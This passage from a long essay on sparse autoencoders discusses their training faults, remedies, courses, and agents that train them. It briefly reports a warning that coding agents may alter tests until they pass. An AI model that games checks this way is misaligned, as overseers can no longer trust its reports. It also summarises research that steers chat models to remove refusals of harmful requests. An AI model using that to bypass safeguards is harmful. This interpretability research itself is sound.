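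A user who had never trained an SAE could have noticed the 128-token fault by running a standard test on long documents. Another reader noticed a weakness from the published table alone, since a rise of 0.3 in the loss is roughly the difference between a Pythia model of 410 million parameters and one of 2.8 billion. But the three people who explained the 128-token fault had all trained SAEs, and they could suggest causes because they knew which choices a trainer makes. Even so, nobody was sure why the commenter's own Pythia dictionaries did not get worse on long passages. One suggestion was that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, while Pythia models encode position in a way that carries over better to longer texts.

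### Too few active latents

Those faults affected one release, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe a fault that may affect most public SAEs. Trainers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers built artificial data with known features. Their toy model has 50 mutually orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. The features fire at random, but some pairs tend to fire together and others tend to exclude each other. Each activation vector is the sum of the features that are firing, and on average 11 fire at once, so the true L0 is 11. They trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features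 exactly. The one with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in the one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features.

Poor training did not cause the result at 5 latents per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and let it use 5 latents per input. Over 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE, with the wrong directions, scored 2.73. The wrong directions gave a lower loss, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

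A smaller example from the same paper shows why a mixture can have lower error than a correct dictionary. Suppose features *A* and *B* each have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. *A* fires alone on 40% of inputs, both fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. A correct dictionary has one latent for *A* and one for *B*. It reconstructs *A* perfectly when *A* fires alone, but when both fire it must leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Its average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

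Now tilt the first latent so that it points along 0.6*A* + 0.4*B*. The error when *A* is alone rises from 0 to 0.308, and the error when both fire falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

which is less than half the error of the correct dictionary, although the tilted latent no longer stands for one feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for a simplified SAE without bias terms. Suppose that on some inputs latent *i* fires while another feature *j* is present but its own latent misses the cut. Call this event *E*, and let *m_i* and *m_j* be the strengths of the two features. If we turn latent *i* towards feature *j* by a small amount *ε*, the loss changes at the rate

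$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid E\,]$$

Training can move an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 began with the correct directions and ended up with mixed ones. Each latent picked up a positive component of features that tended to fire with its own, and a negative component of features that tended not to. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

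This undermines the usual way of comparing dictionaries, which is to prefer the one with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0. Someone who compared the two toy SAEs this way at an L0 of 5 would reject the correct one. Mixed latents may also affect steering, since strengthening one strengthens several concepts at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often disappointed researchers.

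To find the right L0 in a real model, they needed a measure that doesn't require the true features. They took the average similarity between all pairs of directions in the decoder:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right|$$

Here *h* is the number of latents and *d_i* is the direction of latent *i*. If each latent represents one feature, the directions are nearly perpendicular and *c_dec* is small. If latents *i* and *j* both contain some of a third feature, with weights *γ_i* and *γ_j*, the cosine between them becomes *γ_i γ_j* and *c_dec* rises. In the toy model, *c_dec* was lowest at an L0 of 11.

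Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B over a range of L0s, using three random seeds for each L0. In both models, *c_dec* jumped when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which each classifier could use only a few latents. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250. They also collected the L0s of public SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia and SAELens, and most were below 100.

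They report that *c_dec* is almost flat over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so it is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. It also matches the classification results imperfectly, especially at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests, and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where classification benchmarks may not exist. The argument also depends on a model's features being directions that add together, as they are in the toy model.

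Neither Chanin nor Garriga-Alonso worked at a company that produces large suites. Chanin was at University College London and the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and Garriga-Alonso was at MATS. But they were far from ordinary users. Chanin is one of the developers of SAELens and has released SAEs for several recent models. Anyone can compute *c_dec* from released weights in a few lines of code, but the value is informative only when compared across SAEs that differ in L0 alone, and they had to train those SAEs.

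### Latents with holes

The example with *A* and *B* has an even better solution than the tilted latent. *B* never fires without *A*, so one latent can represent *A* alone and the other *A* and *B* together. One latent is then enough for every input, and the error is zero. But the latent for *A* does not fire on inputs that also contain *B*.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had already found this pattern in released SAEs and named it feature absorption. To find latents that detect a word's first letter, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and picked the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S (F1 score of 0.81). It fired on most such words but not on "short".

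Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S". To test whether it carried the letter, Chanin and colleagues switched it off, and the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. Switching it off had almost no effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

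A user browsing Neuronpedia would probably have missed this, because a latent's page lists its strongest activations and a hole is where it doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues could see the hole because the probe identified the words the latent should have fired on. They didn't need to train any SAEs to notice it, and they could then check hundreds that Google DeepMind had released only weeks earlier. They found absorption in every one they tested. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, but no choice of width or L0 removed it.

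They did train SAEs to explain absorption. One had four latents and was trained on an artificial model with four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. They also trained SAEs on small Qwen and Llama models to check that absorption was not peculiar to Gemma Scope. One of them, Bloom, had already trained a public set of SAEs.

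Other researchers found the remedy. Noa Nabeshima, working on a grant, had trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer language model that writes children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general. In one with 1,000, the closest latent often skipped "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. In *matryoshka sparse autoencoders* (2024), Nabeshima proposed training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. The loss is a sum over the sizes *m* of the nested dictionaries:

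$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where *x̂_m* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. A general latent early in the list can't leave "Lily" to a specialised latent further down, because the smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct "Lily" without it.

A week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published the same idea under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024). They had developed it independently in an extension of the MATS programme, with Nanda as mentor. The two groups then worked together on *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nested dictionaries of five sizes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, absorption was 0.05, compared with 0.49 in an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed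 three latents on average to represent a first letter, while the nested SAE needed one.

The nested SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Anyone who ranked the two by reconstruction at a given L0 would have chosen the one with the holes. Bussmann and colleagues trained only the new SAEs, copying SAEBench's settings and data order, and compared them with released SAEs of six other designs that SAEBench had already trained on the same model.

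Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a version of this loss, saying that it reduces absorption. An outside finding about its first suite had taken 15 months to change how it trained its second. Nanda, who leads the team behind Gemma Scope, also co-wrote both of the later Matryoshka papers, so we can't tell whether the team would have adopted the idea as readily if it had come only from Nabeshima.

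Outsiders have found weaknesses in the remedy too. A commenter on Nabeshima's post argued that it works only if the SAE learns the general feature first. Suppose a general feature fires on 30% of inputs with strength 2 and a specific one fires on 15% with strength 10. Missing the general feature adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the squared error, and missing the specific one adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The SAE would probably learn the specific feature first and merge the general one into it. *Feature Hedging* (2025), by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, reports that narrow SAEs mix correlated features because they have too few latents. Nested training relies on narrow dictionaries, so the paper proposes an improved version of it. A user who wants that version for Gemma 3 would have to train it or wait for someone else to, and the Gemma Scope team no longer prioritizes such research.

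### Which abilities came from practice

The table sets out who did what.

| Fault | Who noticed it | Who found the cause | Who retrained or devised a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-gradient bug | A reader of the code | The same reader | Bloom |
| Failure after 128 tokens | A commenter with dictionaries of their own | Riggs, with the commenter and Bloom | Bloom planned new runs |
| L0 too low | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, from SAEs they trained | The same two, with toy models | The same two, on a few layers |
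| Absorption | Chanin and colleagues, from Gemma Scope | The same group, with a four-latent SAE | Nabeshima, Bussmann and colleagues, then Google DeepMind |

Noticing a fault doesn't seem to require much practice in training dictionaries. The first-letter test needed a probe and some downloaded SAEs, and the 128-token fault needed evaluation code and long documents. A release can even make faults easier to notice, since hardly anyone could have trained the hundreds of SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined. More recently, Li used five pairs of public SAEs and found that switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Researchers who draw circuits often assume that the active latents stay the same. Li's correction cut the typical error in the predicted latents from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair, though it made predictions of the model's output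 worse on the one task Li tried. Only the part of the study about random seeds required newly trained SAEs.

Finding the cause of a defect depended more on practice in training SAEs, although the practice could be on a very small scale. A four-latent SAE can be trained on artificial data without a language model. A newcomer could learn a good deal about why SAEs fail from models like that while working on a project that relies on released dictionaries. Everyone who devised a remedy had trained SAEs on at least one language model.

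We should be careful about inferring from these cases that only trainers can find causes. Most people who publish on the faults of SAEs study how to train them, so most published faults will come from trainers whatever users are capable of. The published record also leaves out faults that nobody has found, which matter most if users are poor at noticing faults.

The same few people also keep appearing in this work. Chanin co-wrote the papers on absorption, hedging and L0. Bloom made the GPT-2 release, helped explain absorption and develops SAELens. Nanda mentored both Bloom's project and the Matryoshka one. The GPT-2 release, the second Matryoshka post and the L0 paper all came out of MATS, and the absorption paper came out of LASR Labs, another research programme. Two of these programmes' projects examined Gemma models, and the participants trained SAEs even though Google DeepMind had already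 released a suite for those models. Outside researchers have therefore had the skill to improve released dictionaries, but that skill depends on a small group and on programmes that teach people to train dictionaries. If those programmes taught only how to use dictionaries, users would probably still notice faults but have fewer people to explain and repair them.

### Disagreeing with a producer about L0

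Google DeepMind recommends that most people use SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 for steering. It labels this range "medium" in Gemma Scope 2, between "small" (10 to 20) and "big" (90 to 150), and gives no reason for preferring the medium SAEs to the big ones. All three ranges are below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best.

This does not show that the advice is wrong. Their figure comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 and uses a nested loss that they did not test. Earlier evidence also favours lower values. Among the first Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at L0s of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warned against inferring an "optimal" L0 because the results varied by letter.

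Other evidence supports a higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments suggest that wider SAEs need a higher L0, and the recommended SAEs are eight times as wide as theirs. McDougall and colleagues report that SAEs for Gemma 3 1B performed better at higher L0s, without a significant loss of interpretability. On balance, a user who plans to steer a Gemma 3 model has good reason to try the big SAEs as well as the medium ones.

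A low L0 does make circuits easier to trace, because the researcher may have to follow every active latent. On a 20-token prompt in a 26-layer model, dictionaries with an L0 of 50 produce 26,000 active latents, and dictionaries with an L0 of 200 produce 104,000. But a user can make a dense code sparser after training. In the discussion of the GPT-2 release, a researcher who had worked with Nanda on a circuit reported better results from keeping only the 10 strongest latents of an SAE with an L0 of 50 than from using an SAE trained to an L0 of 10. There is no equally simple way to recover the latents missing from an SAE that is too sparse.

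Users can partly test the recommendation without training anything. At four layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150, and a user can compare them on the task at hand or compute *c_dec* for each. If *c_dec* is still falling steeply between 50 and 150, the medium SAEs are probably too sparse. The other layers have only two targets, 10 and 100. No single-layer SAE in the suite has a target of 200, so a user who concludes that 200 is the right value has to train one.

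Fine-tuning the released weights to a higher L0 would take the least compute, but it may not work. In the toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to the correct 11 during training, and the SAE kept many of its wrong directions. When they lowered L0 from 20 to 11, it learned the right ones. If real SAEs behave the same way, a user who fine-tunes a dictionary that is too sparse could keep the mixtures they hoped to remove, and would do better to start from scratch or from a dictionary that is too dense.

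McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. An outsider training from scratch would have to use public text, so they couldn't be sure whether a better result came from the higher L0 or the different data. The penalty also affects how easily a trainer can find the right L0. With a training recipe from Anthropic, JumpReLU SAEs in the toy model settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths, but the penalty in Gemma Scope 2 requires the trainer to choose the L0 in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to train a range of SAEs to find the correct value at each layer they studied. They covered only a few layers of two small models because doing this at every layer would have taken too much compute.

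## How quickly the skill can be learned again

The fourth premise is that if almost nobody could train a dictionary any more, teaching people again would be slow. Weapons designers needed up to ten years to learn their work. Learning to train a decent dictionary on an ordinary language model takes far less time, though there is less evidence about the harder parts of the skill.

### What a training library passes on

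A newcomer doesn't have to write a training program. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) provides code for both downloading released SAEs and training new ones, and dictionary_learning (Marks and Mueller, 2023) is another such library. According to the SAELens guide *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, one A100 GPU can typically train a decent SAE for a real language model in a matter of hours.

In an early version of EleutherAI's library, sparsify, users could start a training run with one command that named only a model and a text dataset. The program set the number of latents based on the size of the activations, and the learning rate based on the number of latents.

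If a library makes the design choices, a person could train a dictionary and learn as little as someone who downloaded one. This is partly true of the early version of EleutherAI's library, which offered only the TopK design. The SAELens developers now call TopK a "legacy" design and recommend JumpReLU or BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each token. Someone who had only run the training command would not know that the library had chosen TopK for them, or that other developers now advise against it.

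SAELens leaves much more to the user, who picks the model, layer, text, width, design, L0 and number of tokens. Several of these choices can go wrong without an error message. For example, the user also sets the passage length, the setting that caused Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs to fail after 128 tokens. The developers warn that the default settings "may not be optimal for real SAEs". The BatchTopK default is 100 active latents, half of what Chanin, who helps maintain the library, found best for some layers of Gemma 2 2B.

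The settings also depend on one another. The first example in the guide is an L1 SAE for a one-layer model of children's stories, trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. A newcomer might keep that schedule but switch to a JumpReLU SAE with the original Google DeepMind penalty. The SAELens developers find that this version works well only with many tokens, ideally 2 billion or more, which is about 16 times as many. L0 might still be too high at the end of the run. The developers advise increasing the bandwidth and possibly the starting threshold when this happens, but the newcomer would have to work out whether to do that or train for longer.

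With a library, unlike a set of weights, a user can also change one setting, run it again and see what happens. SAEs that people train with SAELens and upload usually come with a file of their settings, which the developers suggest copying as a starting point, so users of some releases can also learn part of how the SAEs were trained. But the file doesn't explain the choice of settings. The guide's first example has no learning-rate warm-up, while Bloom's GPT-2 post credited warm-up with keeping latents alive, and a newcomer can't tell from the settings alone which to follow. The developers also report that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and say they aren't sure why.

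### Courses and mentors

ARENA, a training programme in London for people entering AI safety, publishes its exercises online for free. McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the October 2024 version. By far the longest part taught students to load and interpret released SAEs. A separate part taught them to train SAEs with SAELens and read the evaluation charts. Its examples came from four models, including Gemma 2B and a model that plays Othello. Students could also train SAEs on a toy model with five known features and revive dead latents until every SAE had found all five.

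The exercises still include training SAEs, but this has become easier to skip. *New ARENA material*, a February 2026 announcement, describes splitting the long SAE set in two, one on individual SAEs "and how to use them" and one on circuits. An independent study guide from July 2026, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, still includes an exercise on training and evaluating an SAE, but lists it as optional and "not required to get the core idea". The main work is running released SAEs and inspecting their latents.

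When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it said it planned to replace the first suite with the second in these exercises. That changes which dictionaries students download but is no reason to drop the training exercise. The July study guide still pointed to the first suite, so the change may not have been finished by then. McDougall, who wrote the 2024 exercises, also led Gemma Scope 2, so a leading producer of dictionaries has been teaching newcomers to train them.

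In January 2026, ARENA gave its participants one week for transformers and interpretability, including SAEs. The 29 participants rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and 7.0 afterwards. They estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks. These are self-ratings of a broad subject, and the five days also covered transformers, circuits and probes, which left little time for tuning an SAE. Still, their answers suggest that a capable programmer can learn the basics in weeks.

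ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places, but anyone can do the exercises. Contact with experts is harder to get. The guest speakers that week were McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who all worked on Gemma Scope.

MATS goes further than the ARENA exercises because participants work on open questions with a mentor. An exercise has an expected answer, and its writer has already removed most of the obstacles. A mentor can look at a disappointing run and ask about something the newcomer didn't think to mention, which is also how Collins's laser builders learned. Several of the discoveries about faulty SAEs came from MATS projects. McDougall published the ARENA exercises for a wider audience after talking to Nanda and others involved in MATS, so the two programmes can serve as successive steps. Mentoring would be the slowest route to rebuild, since the mentors must have trained dictionaries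 themselves.

### Practising where the answer is known

A learner who trains an SAE on a real model can't check whether it found the right features, because nobody knows what they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from features they chose. They released it in February 2026 as an extension of SAELens. Each activation vector is

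$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

where *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, *c_i* is its strength (zero for most features on any given sample), and *b* is a fixed offset. The standard version squeezes 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, and about 34 of them fire at once. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to fire together. Most belong to trees in which a feature can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". This kind of hierarchy produces the holes that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma Scope.

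To score an SAE, the program matches each latent to the true feature whose direction is closest and treats the latent as a detector for it. Precision *P* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really present. Recall *R* is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fired. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A separate score measures whether the directions are right. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the similarity within each pair:

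$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here *L* is the number of latents and *w_j* is the decoder direction of latent *j*. A score of 1 means the two directions in each pair point the same way.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. Each SAE took 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100. None recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, but they reconstructed their inputs poorly. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it does in SAEs for real models.

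Another design, matching pursuit, chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. These SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on F1 and MCC. With fewer dimensions, where features overlapped more, they explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

Reconstruction figures alone would mislead a learner into thinking the SAE was getting better. With the true features available, the learner can see the mistake the same day, change one setting and try again. If a latent for "dog" has low recall, the learner can list the samples it missed and check whether they all contain a particular breed. On a real model, Chanin and colleagues had to train probes to get a comparable answer for first letters alone.

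The benchmark also shows that the best L0 doesn't always equal the number of features that fire, although it did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier toy experiment. Here that number is 34, but they used an L0 of 25 in later tests because it suited most of the designs. These SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so they can't represent them all. The same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

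Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate, and recommend checking results on language models too. Students are also unlikely to learn the lesson of AlphaFold3's dead latents from the standard benchmark. Its offset *b* has length 0.5, while a typical activation vector has length 28, so the average activation does not dominate. But users can change any part of the generator, and an offset of length about 400 would bring *γ*, the ratio that Simon and colleagues used to predict dead latents, close to AlphaFold3's value of 15. A teacher could make this change without telling the students and ask them to find out why so many latents had died.

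### Building a language model from scratch

Stanford University's course CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch, responds to a similar worry about language models. According to the course page, the aim is a comprehensive understanding of language models, and the course is modeled on operating systems courses in which students write a whole operating system. The page does not present the course as a remedy for lost skill. That reason comes from a post by one of the 2025 teachers, reproduced in *Stanford CS336 Spring 2025*: "Researchers are becoming detached from the technical details of how LMs work."

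A former self-study student writes in *If you wish to make an LLM from scratch* that higher-level tools let researchers move faster, but that some understanding and practical ability become "increasingly easy to never learn".

In the spring 2026 course, students had about ten weeks and five assignments, and the teachers expected them to write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. They implemented the model and its optimiser, made training run across several GPUs, and filtered raw web pages into training text. No class can afford to train a very large model, so in the third assignment students sent requests to a training service and used the results to predict how larger models would perform. A course on dictionaries could similarly avoid the cost of training large suites by having students train small SAEs and predict the settings for bigger ones.

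A dictionary is a much simpler network than a language model, so a comparable course could be much shorter. Together with ARENA's one week, this suggests that people could relearn ordinary dictionary training in weeks, or at most a few months, as long as the libraries and exercises survive. The claim that the skill is slow to rebuild therefore looks wrong for small dictionaries on familiar models. It is more plausible for large suites, where practice requires hardware that few groups have, and for models on which the usual settings fail. Completing assignments that the teachers already understand is easier than finding out why an unfamiliar run went wrong.

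### Learning with an AI assistant

Teachers disagree about how much AI help learners should accept. Stanford forbids CS336 students to have AI solve the assignments and encourages them to turn off AI autocomplete, because the staff found that autocomplete makes it much harder to engage deeply with the material. ARENA also used to recommend doing its exercises without AI help. *New ARENA material* now recommends that more people use language models to get through the exercises faster and complete only those that seem worthwhile.

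In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to do two small programming tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

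The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic gives average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others did not. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The people without AI ran into more errors and solved them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

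Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
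| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. The people who asked may already have been more curious or more able. The average effect of having an assistant is much better supported, because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to it at random. But they measured learning within an hour or so, and we don't know whether the gap would last.

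Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also qualified for in-person contests that forbid AI. The patterns were consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about causes than Shen and Tamkin's.

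Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because agents carry out whole tasks and users no longer have to think through what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A newcomer who has an agent train an SAE may therefore get a good SAE but little practice at debugging, the part of the skill that people need most when a dictionary for a new model goes wrong. The newcomer would probably learn much more by asking the agent to explain a strange histogram and then testing the explanation on synthetic data.

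### Agents that do the training

Someone who doesn't want to learn how to train an SAE can leave the whole job to an agent. Nous Research's Hermes agent can load *SAELens*, a set of instructions written by Orchestra Research, when a user wants to train or analyse SAEs. The training recipe has fallen behind the SAELens library. In the Chinese edition, the agent can choose between L1, gated and TopK designs, all of which the library's developers now class as legacy. A capable agent could read the current SAELens guide instead, but one that followed the recipe as written would train an outdated kind of SAE.

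The job suits agents well. The code is short, the runs take little compute, and SynthSAEBench gives a score against known features within minutes. A high score there would not show that the agent could handle a model like Evo1, where latents kept dying even after centring. *New ARENA material* also warns that agents which keep revising their own code may alter the tests until they pass, so researchers should prevent the agent from editing the scoring program.

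*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents on a related task, post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw model into one that performs a task well. The researchers condensed 908 documents from open training projects into short files of advice, including one on diagnosing failures that raise no error. The agents consulted the files 18 to 60 times per run on average, depending on the task. One file explained how to record new lessons for later use, but no agent added a file in any run. If dictionary training went the same way, agents would reuse people's written advice but leave no record when they met a new kind of failure.

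Written advice may also help less than expected. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on ordinary software tasks with and without such files, and found that the files raised the overall share of requirements met only from 76.59% to 76.93%. The files covered whole subjects, while each task needed something specific. Advice may help agents more with dictionary training, which is more specialised, but this result is a reason not to assume that writing the know-how down is enough.

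Agents may still encourage people to write down more of their tacit knowledge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, who described turning their tacit knowledge into instructions and standards for AI. If an experienced trainer writes such instructions for an agent, a newcomer can read them too. Choudhuri adds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge it.

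Whether an agent's know-how counts as the field's depends on what the field needs trainers for. If it only needs new dictionaries for familiar kinds of model, an agent that any researcher can run is as useful as a colleague who knows how to train them, and the field needs fewer such people. The field would still depend on the company that runs the agent, much as it now depends on the groups that release pretrained suites, unless people also kept open models and instructions that could do the work. For unfamiliar models, the field also needs someone to notice that a result is wrong and explain why. An agent that worked out why latents die on a new model, and left an explanation others could test, could reasonably count as one of the field's trainers.

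## What the saved time is worth and what the lost practice costs

The other half of the fourth premise is that the lost practice harms the field more than the time saved by downloading helps it. This might be true even if people can relearn ordinary dictionary training in weeks. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit, but studies that used released dictionaries give some idea of both.

### Studies that relied on released dictionaries

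Researchers often claim that switching off a few latents changes one behaviour of a model and disturbs the rest less than steering along a single broad direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this on chat models' refusal of harmful requests, comparing the methods at equal amounts of change to the activations. They counted a harmful reply only if it was coherent, because strong interventions can produce gibberish that an automated judge marks as unsafe.

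On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Luo and colleagues found that applying the broad direction at the SAE's layer alone had a larger effect than switching off latents. The gap held at every level of disturbance and reached 29 percentage points. Switching off latents had looked more efficient in the first comparison, where the direction's effect was spread over all layers. On Llama 3.1 8B and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the SAEs kept a large lead, though only over the all-layer version of the direction.

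The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Three university researchers could probably have trained an SAE for the smallest of the four models, but training one for the 27-billion-parameter model would have been much harder. Using their own SAEs would also have weakened the test, since the claims are mostly about the SAEs that other researchers use.

Some researchers use a released suite to check a finding on a second model. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) proposes a way to choose latents for steering. The researchers tested it mainly on a Llama model and repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs from two layers. On Gemma, their method did better than a plain prompt instruction in five of seven modes. Training SAEs just for this check would probably have taken more work than the check itself, so without a release the researchers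 might well have skipped it.

Other questions need many dictionaries. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a latent's geometry, measured before steering, predicts how easily the latent steers a model. The experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs from five layers of two Gemma 2 models, then SAEs for a Llama and a Qwen model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on Gemma 2 2B with one SAE for each of its 26 layers, all on a single machine with four A40 GPUs. One 2026 paper reported training an SAE in three hours on a faster GPU. At that speed, 26 SAEs would take 78 GPU-hours, or about 20 hours on four GPUs. Even if each A40 were two or three times slower, the machine could have trained them all in two or three days, so the release mainly saved the researchers the work of tuning 26 runs and finding out which had failed.

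The planning paper also shows that a user can get results from SAEs without knowing their design. It describes the SAEs as TopK with 32 active latents and an input of 2,048 activations, but Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations at that point. The researchers may have loaded a different set or described the right one wrongly. Someone who had trained the SAEs would have chosen both settings and would be less likely to make either mistake.

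### One flaw in many papers

Google DeepMind's team found a weakness in its first suite, Gemma Scope, by using it. The team had trained the suite's SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, never on the models' replies. When these SAEs did badly at detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues suspected the training text was the cause and trained SAEs on real conversations, both from scratch and by fine-tuning the old ones. Both approaches helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to linear probes.

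They published this in March 2025. The three 2026 studies above all paired Gemma 2 chat models with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were not trained on chat replies. Refusal appears in replies, so the SAE may have underperformed on Gemma 2 9B partly because of its training text and not because of the method. To find out, Luo and colleagues would have had to fine-tune the SAE themselves.

Agreement between such studies is a weak check. Suppose, with invented numbers, any one training run has a 10% chance of producing a misleading latent for some concept. If three groups each train their own dictionary, the chance that all three are misled is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If they all download the same one, the chance is one in ten, and a fourth paper using that dictionary would not lower it.

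*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* documents a flaw of this kind. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction, *A*. One SAE may rebuild *A* from two latents that point along *A + B* and *A − B*, where *B* is another direction. When both fire equally, the *B* parts cancel. A second SAE, with different random starting weights, may use *A + C* and *A − C*, where *C* is a third direction, and the usual loss does not favor either pair.

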